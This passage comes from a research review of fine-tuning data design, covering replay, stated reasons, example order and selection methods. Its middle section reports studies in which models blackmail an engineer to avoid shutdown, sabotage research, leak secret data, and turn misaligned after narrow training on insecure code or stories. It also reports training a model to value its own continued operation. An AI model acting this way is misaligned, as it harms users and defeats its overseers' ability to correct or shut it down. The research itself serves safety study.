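The mixture contained 2,956 replay examples, about 23% of the total. It recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept most of the new behaviour. Adding replay afterwards restored the accuracy but erased almost all of the behaviour. That last result came from a separate series of training runs, so the size of the difference is less reliable than its direction.

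Some of the lost accuracy came from the model not finishing its answers. In a related run that updated all the model's weights, the model gave a final answer to about 71% of the science questions, compared with 98% before training. Replay raised this to 96%. The trained model was also less accurate on the questions it did finish.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replay responses. It was 71.7% when Qwen answered the ordinary prompts and 38.9% when Claude Sonnet answered the same ones. This check used only one training run per author, but the difference is large. It suggests that replay works by continuing to train the model on its own way of reasoning, and that a wider mixture of requests isn't enough.

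### What one form leaves out

If familiarity explains part of the benefit of consistency, a developer doesn't need every response to look alike. A uniform set may also make the model's own responses less varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found across several model families that SFT narrows the range of a model's outputs. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the training set and forgetting some of the variety it learned in pretraining.

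If 98 of 100 demonstration replies about houseplants are bulleted lists and two are single sentences, the model may learn to write only lists, even if the users who got those two replies needed only a sentence. If all 100 are lists, the model has no other format to learn from. To reduce this narrowing, Klypa and Cherednichenko change the loss so that training puts more weight on tokens the model predicts poorly and makes the model less overconfident. Their experiments compare loss functions rather than uniform and varied training sets, so they don't show how much of the narrowing comes from a consistent style.

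In Li and colleagues' study of topics, tags and words, varied wording helped even though one model had written all the responses, so the gain is compatible with a consistent voice. SCAR instead measures whether responses resemble one another in features such as sentence length and layout. LIMA's examples also had a fairly consistent style, and adding 30 conversations in a format they had lacked still improved the model greatly.

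A developer could therefore use one familiar voice in every response and vary the length and layout to suit the request. The answer to the basil question might be a single sentence if the user wants a quick answer, or a list of checks if they have already tried watering less. A ranker trained to prefer one model's usual style could discard the one-sentence answer because that model rarely writes answers that short.

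## Experiments on models: reasons given in the response

A one-line answer such as "Water it less" also leaves out the reason. A model trained on that advice could learn that yellow leaves always mean a plant needs less water. An answer that also explains that waterlogged roots run short of oxygen doesn't support that rule, because the explanation doesn't apply to a plant in dry soil. Most experiments on whether including reasons helps come from safety training, where researchers want good conduct to carry over to situations the demonstrations don't cover.

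### Advice for people in dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional tests. In one test, a model handling a company's email reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Before training, its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) was 22%.

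The first demonstrations closely resembled the tests. Claude generated dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and a judge model removed every response in which the AI acted unethically. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining responses reduced the rate of unethical conduct on the tests only to 15%, although every response showed the right conduct in a very similar situation.

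The researchers then changed how Claude wrote the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. The most effective version told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, work openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond this way without being told to. These responses contained more reasoning about ethics and values, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

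The last approach used demonstrations that don't resemble the tests. In them, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one, a security specialist for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. The model declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only the actions that are easy to reverse. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests.

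| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, more reasoning about values | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

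### What the rewriting changed

To produce the advice, Claude first wrote a scenario based on part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and then drafted and revised the user's message. It answered that message while its system prompt contained a helpful instruction. A fresh copy of Claude then read the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match that part more closely. The misconduct rate was 2% without the revision of the user's message, which is within the margin of error, and 19% without the final rewrite.

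The rewrite was therefore essential, but it isn't clear that it helped by adding reasons. Claude had written the earlier answers under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they probably gave reasons too. The rewrite could instead have improved the advice, removed mistakes or changed the tone.

The test-like dilemmas raise the same difficulty. Kutasov and colleagues print a response written without any special instruction, in which an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks. In the response from the improved set, the AI reasons at more length about its obligations, but it also behaves better, since it plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The comparison is therefore between less and more ethical reasoning, with some difference in conduct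 as well.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also varied the setting, using reinforcement learning rather than demonstrations. Their existing safety exercises were mostly plain chats in which a user asks for something harmful. They kept the users' messages and added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task, but performance on the misconduct tests improved faster. The improvement is called "small but significant" in their results and substantial in their introduction, so its size is uncertain. The finding suggests that variety in situations matters even when the extra material is irrelevant to the request, though nobody has shown that the same holds for SFT.

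### A rule about boxes

The effect of a stated reason is easier to see in a simpler experiment by De la Fuente and Conmy. They wanted a model to put its final answer in a box, a convention in mathematics, whatever the question was about. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 simple maths problems with worked solutions and boxed answers, then tested it on other requests, such as those for gift advice and technical help.

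The model boxed 10.3% of its answers to these requests, so the habit it had learned was mostly limited to maths. The researchers then added one sentence to the start of every training response, saying that the writer always boxes the final answer. The problems and solutions stayed the same, but the rate rose to 94.5%.

They also tried replacing the rule with sentences that have nothing to do with boxes:

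| First sentence of each training response | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Various irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question." | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| The rule about boxing | 94.5% |

The researchers can't explain the 62.5%. They suggest that the sentence may encourage the model to treat any request as a problem with a formatted answer. Another possibility is that the model learns to start every response with the same opening, which makes the text resemble its training examples, so it continues as they did. This might explain the smaller increases, but not why some sentences worked so much better than others. Stating the rule still added 32 percentage points to the best irrelevant sentence's result.

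In another version, the training loss ignored the boxed answers, so the model received no direct training to produce them. It still boxed 97.4% of its answers outside maths. The most likely explanation is that it had learned to write the rule and then followed what it had written. The chance of a boxed answer can be split up as

P(box) = s · b + (1 − s) · u

where s is the chance that the model writes the rule, b is the chance that it boxes its answer after doing so, and u is the chance that it boxes its answer otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s and b are both 0.97 and u is still 0.10. The total is 0.944, close to the observed rate, even though the model is no more likely than before to use a box when it hasn't written the rule.

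Two other checks fit this account. Placing the rule at the start of a model's answer during testing made boxing more likely. When the researchers trained a related model with the rule in any of the first five sentences, it boxed 95.6% of its non-maths answers, so the rule doesn't have to come first. A stricter test would be to stop the trained model from writing the rule and check whether it still boxed its answers.

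### Two reasons for sparing a spider

The boxing rule is hardly a reason, since it describes what the writer does without explaining why. De la Fuente and Conmy used responses with fuller explanations to train Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals. One training set contained GPT-4.1's first answers, and a second contained its more explicit rewrites. Both had five answers to each of 500 everyday questions. For a third set, GPT-4.1 kept the recommendations but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones.

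One user asks whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it. All three responses recommend moving it. The first two mention that a spider may be able to suffer, while the third says that moving it avoids mess.

On 200 new prompts, the models trained on either set with moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than the untrained model or the one trained on practical reasons. They still gave normal answers to questions about coding and factual science, and did not bring up animals everywhere.

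Extra length probably doesn't explain the result, because the practical version had about the same level of detail. The presence of reasoning doesn't explain it either, since every version gave reasons. However, the judge scored how much concern for animals each answer expressed, and the practical version's training text had that concern removed. The experiment therefore shows that models pick up the kind of reason they trained on, but not that they would make better decisions about animals.

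The researchers repeated the comparison with a model trained to value its own continued operation, and again the most explicit reasons had the strongest effect. The control was weaker here because its responses still included reasons to keep the system running, such as avoiding disruption to users.

### The same demonstrations, different values

A developer can also supply the reasons before the demonstrations, in separate documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) do this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and SFT, they train the model on many synthetic documents that discuss a Model Spec (a document setting out how the model should behave) and explain its principles. They then train the model on demonstrations in the usual way.

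One experiment illustrates the method with demonstrations of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These could come from a general preference for affordable things, a fondness for American things, or just a taste for certain cheeses. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both copies were then trained on the same demonstrations.

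After training, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese demonstrations showed these values less strongly, so the demonstrations contributed even though they couldn't determine the values on their own.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the method reduces misconduct. Their spec discusses why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations, while the tests put the model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it might be replaced.

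| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same rate of misconduct. This comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. Qwen3-32B also reached a rate close to zero without the documents when given enough demonstrations with written-out reasoning, so the documents may help most when demonstrations are scarce.

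Another experiment compared three specs. The first stated five rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule as an excuse for harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the basic rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

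OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months earlier, reports less encouraging results. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through training in maths, coding and reasoning.

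On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the models ranked as expected. On most tests of conversation, the two sets of documents had similar effects, and the model behaved at least as well with either set as with none. On one test, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

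OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment in any form may have made the subject more salient. This is a serious alternative to the idea that models absorb values from what they read, but it can't explain the cheese experiment, in which different documents led to different values. The two studies also used different methods. OpenAI's documents described choices in fictional scenarios and weren't followed by alignment demonstrations, while the cheese documents explained the preferences the model was about to learn.

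### Narrow demonstrations with broad effects

Demonstrations can imply something about their author without giving reasons. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and also found it with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad advice might suggest selling counterfeit goods when asked how to make money quickly.

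For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Training on the correct answers did not cause the effect, so the subject can't be responsible. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the code was still insecure, but users had a good reason to ask for it: they wanted it for teaching. According to *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), a brief secondhand summary, the broad misbehaviour disappears when the prompt explicitly requests the harmful code. The result suggests that models generalise partly from what a response implies about its writer.

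This protection may be incomplete. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, describes his later tests of prompts that gave an innocent explanation for bad behaviour. These prompts made models look almost entirely aligned, but the misbehaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the training context.

Training a model on good responses to one kind of request can also improve its behaviour on others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a Mistral 7B model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary requests and 500 requests from a single category of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had revised the responses to the harmful requests to fit one of four ethical outlooks. The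 fine-tuned models were safer across many categories of harm, including one that the researchers had carefully removed from each training set.

The models also took on the outlook behind the responses. For example, those trained on responses that judged acts by their consequences agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about absolute duties. All four outlooks used the same starting prompts, so the difference must have come from the responses. However, the test measured only the models' stated views, which may differ from how they act.

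### Learning from characters in stories

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the model trains on responses that it appears to give as itself. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training on stories about other people instead. Researchers at Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 demonstrations in which a user asks for a story and the response is a story about one person helping another. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the helper, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice.

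After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. The test topics were new, and none of the conversations involved writing a story.

Another experiment kept the helper's spoken advice useful and changed only the narration. Some stories used body language to suggest that the helper liked working on spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support, and others suggested the reverse. No helper stated a preference. The researchers then asked the trained model, Kimi-K2.6, to choose between tasks:

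| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No attitude suggested | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The preference carried over to puzzles and comforting media, neither of which appeared in the stories. A developer who checked only whether the advice was correct would have approved both sets.

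Whether a model shows an attribute also depends on which characters have it. In another experiment, when told not to do something, helpful characters talked about bees and dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers swapped the two subjects in half the runs. The trained model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. With a system prompt to be dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'.

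Even a detail with no role in the plot could affect how often the model adopted a helper's habits. In otherwise identical text, some helpers had objects from famous universities such as Yale, and others had objects from less prestigious ones. The model adopted the first group's habits 49.6% of the time and the second group's 21.7%.

### Does the model infer a character or a rule?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose one explanation for broad effects like these. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of character, because its training text has many kinds of author. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A demonstration then serves as evidence about which character the assistant is:

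P(character | responses) ∝ P(character) × ∏ P(response | prompt, character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance the writer is malicious. A malicious writer answers an ordinary coding request with insecure code 50% of the time, and a well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability that the writer is malicious rises to 34%, and after two it rises to 96%. But if the user asks for insecure code for a class, both kinds of writer are about equally likely to supply it, so the probability stays at about 1%.

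SFT could have a similar effect without carrying out this calculation. Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it in the original model caused misbehaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour.

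The stories are harder to explain in this way. A story about someone who mentions bees contains no direct information about the assistant that wrote it, and no familiar type of person mentions bees when told not to do something. The Truthful AI researchers propose instead that a model repeats a learned pattern when its internal state resembles the state in which it learned the pattern. A helpful character and the assistant produce similar states, so the model carries the habit from one to the other. This would also explain why a system prompt can reverse the preference. The theory is looser, though, because it doesn't specify in advance which states will count as similar.

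Anthropic is confident that selecting a persona is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it fully explains their behaviour. The boxing experiment gives some reason for that caution, because an irrelevant sentence with no obvious connection to any character or rule had a large effect.

### Quality, length and consistency

Better responses could produce some of the same results without any inference about character. In the advice experiment, the final rewrite may have worked because it corrected poor answers. This explanation is less plausible for *Story Imprinting*, where the spoken advice was good in both sets of spreadsheet stories, and for the cheese experiment, where the demonstrations were identical.

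Responses that give reasons also tend to be longer, but length alone is a weak explanation for their benefits. Kutasov and colleagues' two sets of test-like dilemmas had about the same number of tokens, though the total probably includes long prompts. Longer answers can also be worse. In *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026), two models wrote demonstrations for the same 107 instructions on how to act as an agent, and both sets passed the same automatic check. A model with 4 billion weights took a median of 17 turns per solution, and a larger model took 4. On a software set-up not used in these demonstrations, adding the long solutions to the training data lowered the score from 63.5 to 52.5, while adding the short ones raised it to 70.2.

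The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the model is staying consistent with what it has just written. After training on the advice, Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the blackmail test by listing its options, explaining why blackmail would be wrong, and accepting the shutdown. A model that has just written that blackmail would betray its principles is unlikely to continue with a threat. The effect is useful to a developer whatever its cause, but it might disappear if the model had to act without explaining itself first. Reasoning written before acting can also lead to harm, as when Li and colleagues' models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify it.

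### A developer testing its own models

The most striking figures here come from a company that wrote the constitution, generated the training data with its own model and designed the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out other kinds of misconduct, that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and that other companies may get different results. They also used the misconduct tests to compare many versions of the training data, so luck may have inflated the best version's score. Luck is unlikely to explain a fall from 15% to 3%, but it could explain smaller differences.

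Li and colleagues' study shares three authors with *Teaching Claude Why*, but it used open models, so outsiders could check it. De la Fuente and Conmy tested two released versions of Qwen3-32B. The average rate of misconduct was 12.3% for the version trained on demonstrations alone and 4.3% for the version trained on documents first. The whole improvement was in how often the model sent out secret data, which fell from 20% to zero. The rate at which it let someone die in a simulated scenario rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

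They then trained both versions further on harmless, unrelated requests. At its worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, compared with 39% for the version with them. The researchers ran this comparison only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. The result suggests that explanations can help a model retain what it learned, though a test given straight after the initial training would not show this.

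Almost all of these experiments measured misconduct, stated values or a simple habit. None compared ordinary helpful answers with and without reasons and then asked users which model helped them more. The closest evidence on beneficial behaviour more generally comes from *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found gains beyond the areas they trained on, but they rewarded good behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In an answer about a basil plant, a reason helps the user decide whether the advice fits their own plant, but a discussion of ethics would only make the answer longer.

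## Experiments on people and models: the order of examples

After choosing a set of demonstrations, a developer has to decide what order to present them in. In blocked practice, a learner sees every example of one kind before starting on the next, such as 50 questions about houseplants followed by 50 about tax. In interleaved practice, the two kinds are mixed. A curriculum orders examples by difficulty, usually from easy to hard. SFT software normally shuffles the examples, so interleaving is the default.

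### Learning to recognise painters

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, expected blocking to work better than interleaving, because seeing one artist's paintings in a row should make it easier to notice what they have in common. They showed 120 undergraduates six landscapes by each of 12 artists, for three seconds each, with the artist's name underneath. Each student saw six of the artists in blocks and the other six interleaved. The students then had to name the artist who had painted each of a series of new pictures.

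In the first round of the test, participants named the right artist 61% of the time after interleaving and 35% of the time after blocking, a difference of about one standard deviation (d = 0.99). In a second experiment, 72 students each saw only one kind of order, and they scored 59% after interleaving and 36% after blocking.

Kornell and Bjork also tested whether interleaving had taught students the artists' styles better or just helped them remember the names. They asked another 80 students only whether each new painting was by an artist they had studied. The students recognised 77% of paintings by the interleaved artists and 67% of those by the blocked ones, with similar rates of false alarms. The advantage of interleaving was smaller in this test (d = 0.41).

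Most of the students didn't notice that interleaving helped them. In the first experiment, 78% did better with interleaving, yet 78% said afterwards that blocking had been at least as effective. Blocked study probably feels easier, which makes people's impressions a poor guide to the best order.

### When blocking works better for people

Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, combined 238 effect sizes from 59 studies with 8,466 participants. On average, interleaving had an advantage of g = 0.42, slightly smaller than the worked-example effect. The advantage varied a lot with the material:

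| Material | Advantage of interleaving (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Photographs | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
| Words | −0.39 | −0.64 to −0.14 |

Explanatory texts showed no significant effect. A correction for unpublished studies lowered the overall average to 0.29, although differences between materials may have distorted that estimate.

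A common explanation is that interleaving puts different categories side by side, which makes their differences easier to see, while blocking makes it easier to see what members of a category share. Interleaving should then help most with categories that people easily confuse, and the meta-analysis found that it did. But it also found that interleaving helped less when members of the same category looked alike, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

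People learned better from blocked examples when the materials were words. In one such study, people used examples such as "eagle" and "cave" to work out which features, such as being green or able to fly, defined a new concept. The hard part was finding what very different words had in common. But few studies used words, and Brunmair and Richter warn that the type of task, rather than the use of words, could explain the result.

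What a teacher interleaves also matters. In a 2013 study of fractions, children did better with interleaved types of task than with interleaved types of picture, such as number lines and circles.

Interleaving clearly helped people when one item followed another immediately (g = 0.73), but didn't reliably help when there was a gap of 10 or 30 seconds between items (g = 0.22). This suggests that people learn by comparing neighbouring items. In SFT, the model normally processes each demonstration separately and can't compare it with the one before, so this benefit of interleaving is unlikely to carry over.

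### Examples in the prompt and changes to the weights

A language model can learn from examples in two ways. In in-context learning, the examples are in the prompt and the weights stay fixed. Given "strawberry: red, banana: yellow, plum:", a model can continue with "purple", but the lesson lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. SFT uses in-weight learning, which changes the weights in response to errors, so the lesson remains after the examples are gone.

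Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, argue that these two kinds of learning favour opposite orders, and that people show a similar pattern. In an earlier experiment they cite, people learned categories better from blocked examples when a simple rule separated the categories (d = 0.47), but better from interleaved examples when no simple rule did (d = 0.33).

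They gave neural networks a task from another study of people. Each of 25 coloured animals has a place on a five-by-five grid, where colour determines one coordinate and species the other. The learner sees nine animals, which make up one full row and one full column, and must place the other 16. In the blocked order, the learner might see all the blue animals and then all the alligators. While every animal is blue, only species can explain the change in position. In the original study, 47 of 58 people (81%) generalised to new animals after blocked practice, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) after interleaved practice.

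The preprint of the study, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), gives the networks' exact accuracies:

| Learner | Tested on | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, examples in the prompt | New animals | 93.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5, examples in the prompt | New animals | 96.3% | 78.8% |
| Small network, examples in the prompt | New animals | 100% | 23.3% |
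| Small network, learning only through its weights | Studied animals | 44.6% | 100% |

Blocking was better for examples in the prompt, and interleaving was better for training. The small network's better results with blocked prompts are weak evidence, because the researchers had first trained it on 12,000 similar tasks that were all blocked. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 didn't have this training, so their results are more informative, though GPT-3.5's difference wasn't statistically significant on its own. Both models are several years old, and the task used a grid of animals, which is very different from a request for advice.

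When the researchers rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that colour and species each affected both coordinates, Llama 2 placed only about 24% of the new animals correctly in either order, and GPT-3.5 placed almost none correctly. Grouping examples in a prompt therefore seems to help when the model can already recognise the kind of rule they follow.

### Why training in blocks causes forgetting

Blocked training fails because of catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a network learned earlier. A model with two weights is enough to show how. Suppose it predicts the length of a reply as

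length = b + c · t

where t is 1 for a tax question and 0 for a houseplant question. Houseplant questions need short replies (0), tax questions need long ones (1), and both weights start at zero.

The houseplant block comes first and changes nothing, because the model already predicts 0. In the tax block, each update raises b and c by the same amount, until both reach 0.5 and the prediction for tax is correct. But the model now predicts 0.5 for houseplants too, because both topics use b. If the questions were mixed, the houseplant examples would keep lowering b until b = 0 and c = 1, which gives the correct prediction for both topics.

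The same effect was larger in the small network. In a task with two categories, the network got 50% of the studied items right after blocked training and 98% to 100% after interleaved training. However, it didn't learn to generalise in the animal task, even with interleaving. When it learned only through its weights, it placed every studied animal correctly but did poorly on new ones.

Russin and colleagues also separately varied the order of examples within prompts and the order of training updates, in a network that could learn from both. The network placed new animals correctly and did not forget what it had learned when each prompt grouped related examples but the training updates came in a mixed order. A developer can do the same by grouping related examples within each prompt and shuffling the training set.

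Learning from the prompt also reduced how much a network retained once the examples were gone. A network that could infer the answer from examples in its prompt made few errors, so its weights changed little. When Russin and colleagues suppressed the network's attention to some of the examples, it learned more slowly but retained more.

### From easy to hard

Machine learning researchers have long used curricula, and early tests in instruction tuning were encouraging. In *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023) generated demonstrations covering subjects from middle school to graduate level, then ordered them by subject level and instruction complexity. Compared with random shuffling, this order raised scores by 4.76 points on TruthfulQA, 2.98 on MMLU, 2.8 on OpenBookQA and 1.28 on the harder part of ARC. All four are question-answering tests, so the gains are weak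 evidence that the model gave users better advice.

In *A Preliminary Study of the Intrinsic Relationship between Complexity and Alignment* (2023), the choice of examples mattered at least as much as their order. The experiment used three sets of increasingly complex instructions. Training on them from easy to hard worked better than mixing them or going from hard to easy, but slightly worse than using only the hardest set throughout training.

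Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty Is Not Enough*, argue that sorting by difficulty wastes the start of training on things the model already knows. Their method, difficulty-utility curriculum learning (DUCL), gives each example a score:

score = difficulty ÷ utility

The method represents what the model already knows as a distribution of texts. An example's difficulty is how far learning it would shift that distribution, and its utility is how much closer the shift would bring the distribution to the target data. Each example's score is its difficulty divided by its utility, and examples with lower scores come first. If two examples both have a difficulty of 2 but their utilities are 4 and 1, they score 0.5 and 2, so the more useful one comes earlier.

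DUCL doesn't follow the ranking strictly, because neighbouring examples can be too similar. It draws each batch at random from a window that starts with the lowest scores and gradually widens to include the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths solutions in three different orders:

| Order | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
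|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 73.4 | 54.7 |
| Shuffled | 80.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 54.6 | 53.8 |
| Lowest perplexity first | 77.6 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| DUCL | 81.6 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 57.7 | 55.2 |

DUCL beat shuffling by 1.4 points on average, while sorting by perplexity did a point worse than shuffling. These differences are small and have no margins of error. DUCL's lead is one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and six out of 500 on MATH-500.

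The gain may be mostly in speed. When the researchers continued the pretraining of another model on 20 billion tokens of mathematical text, DUCL needed 2,000 steps to reach a loss that shuffling reached in 3,000. By the end, the losses were almost identical (1.4262 and 1.4267), although DUCL still scored about two points higher on three maths tests.

### A controlled test and some softer curricula

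If an easy-to-hard order helps anywhere, it should help with problems whose solutions combine simpler steps. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer-generated arithmetic and logic problems, where they could set the number of steps or characters exactly. They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion weights on the easier problems and tested them on harder ones. They used the same number of training updates for every order.

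No easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy or mixed schedule consistently beat shuffling, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. For example, reinforcement learning raised a small Llama model's accuracy on arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps from 3% to 27% with shuffled examples and to 28% with an easy-to-hard order. Mordig and colleagues caution that order might still affect how fast models learn, or matter more for larger models and less tidy language.

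Some newer methods set the probability of drawing each example instead of fixing its position. In *LLM Complexity* (2026), the chance of drawing an example with complexity C, on a scale from 0 to 1, is proportional to exp(−C/τ). If τ is 0.25, the easiest examples are about 55 times as likely to be drawn as the hardest. If τ is 2, they are only 1.6 times as likely. Raising τ during training gradually shifts the mixture from mostly easy examples towards an even one. Over three runs with a model of 1.7 billion weights, this curriculum gave higher average accuracy than shuffling or curricula based on length or running time.

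This result and the negative one could both be right, since they come from different tasks and measures of difficulty. But there are also many possible curricula. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) tests five families of difficulty measure, each from easy to hard and from hard to easy, which makes ten orders even without varying the pace. If a study tries several and highlights the best, luck alone could produce a lead of a point or two.

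### How much order matters beside content

Ordinary shuffling already mixes examples thoroughly. Suppose a set contains ten kinds of request in equal numbers and the software trains on batches of 64. The chance that a batch contains none of a given kind is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But a kind that makes up only 1% of the set would be missing from about half the batches. The order within a batch makes essentially no difference, because the software combines the errors from all 64 examples before it changes the weights.

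Repeated passes over the data weaken a curriculum further. If every pass uses the same easy-to-hard order, each new pass jumps from the hardest examples back to the easiest. *Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, by Hu, Tang and colleagues, proposes a method that sorts examples from easy to hard early in training and shuffles them later to avoid overfitting.

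On tests with right answers, the reported gains from ordering examples rather than shuffling them range from nothing to about five points. There is much less evidence on open-ended requests. Changing the examples' content can have a much larger effect. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the order changed the IFEval score by less than four points, while training only on maths lowered it by 15 to 19. In Zhang and colleagues' study, replacing half of a maths set with general requests raised IFEval scores by a similar amount.

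Order matters much more when a developer trains a model on different kinds of data in separate stages. In de la Fuente and Conmy's replay experiments, mixing a model's own ordinary responses with the new demonstrations kept most of the new behaviour, while adding them afterwards erased almost all of it. A developer who wants to add a new habit without losing an old one therefore has good reason to mix demonstrations of both, but much less reason to sort the mixture from easy to hard.

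## Comparisons of automatic selection methods

Most of the experiments so far tried to isolate one property of demonstrations. Researchers also compare complete methods for choosing demonstrations automatically, many of which combine several properties. In these comparisons, each method scores the examples in the same large pool and uses the scores to pick the same number of examples (the budget). The researchers then fine-tune one copy of a model on each subset and give every copy the same tests.

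When a selection rule beats the alternatives, it has chosen a good subset for the pool, model and tests used. The subsets being compared usually differ in several ways at once, so the result doesn't show which property made the winning subset good. Ablations of the rule can narrow down the cause.

### Deita

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) introduced Deita, a selection method that later studies often include for comparison. The researchers first ran controlled studies of three properties: the complexity of requests, the quality of responses and the diversity of the set. Deita combines their measures of all three. Two scoring models, trained on ChatGPT's ratings, rate each example's complexity and quality. Deita ranks the examples by these scores and works down the list, skipping any that are too similar to one it has already picked. Models trained on its selections matched or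 beat leading open models of the time, which had used about ten times as much data.

The results for complexity may partly reflect length, given the bias towards long sequences that Mirza and colleagues found in that score.

### Examples that help with other examples

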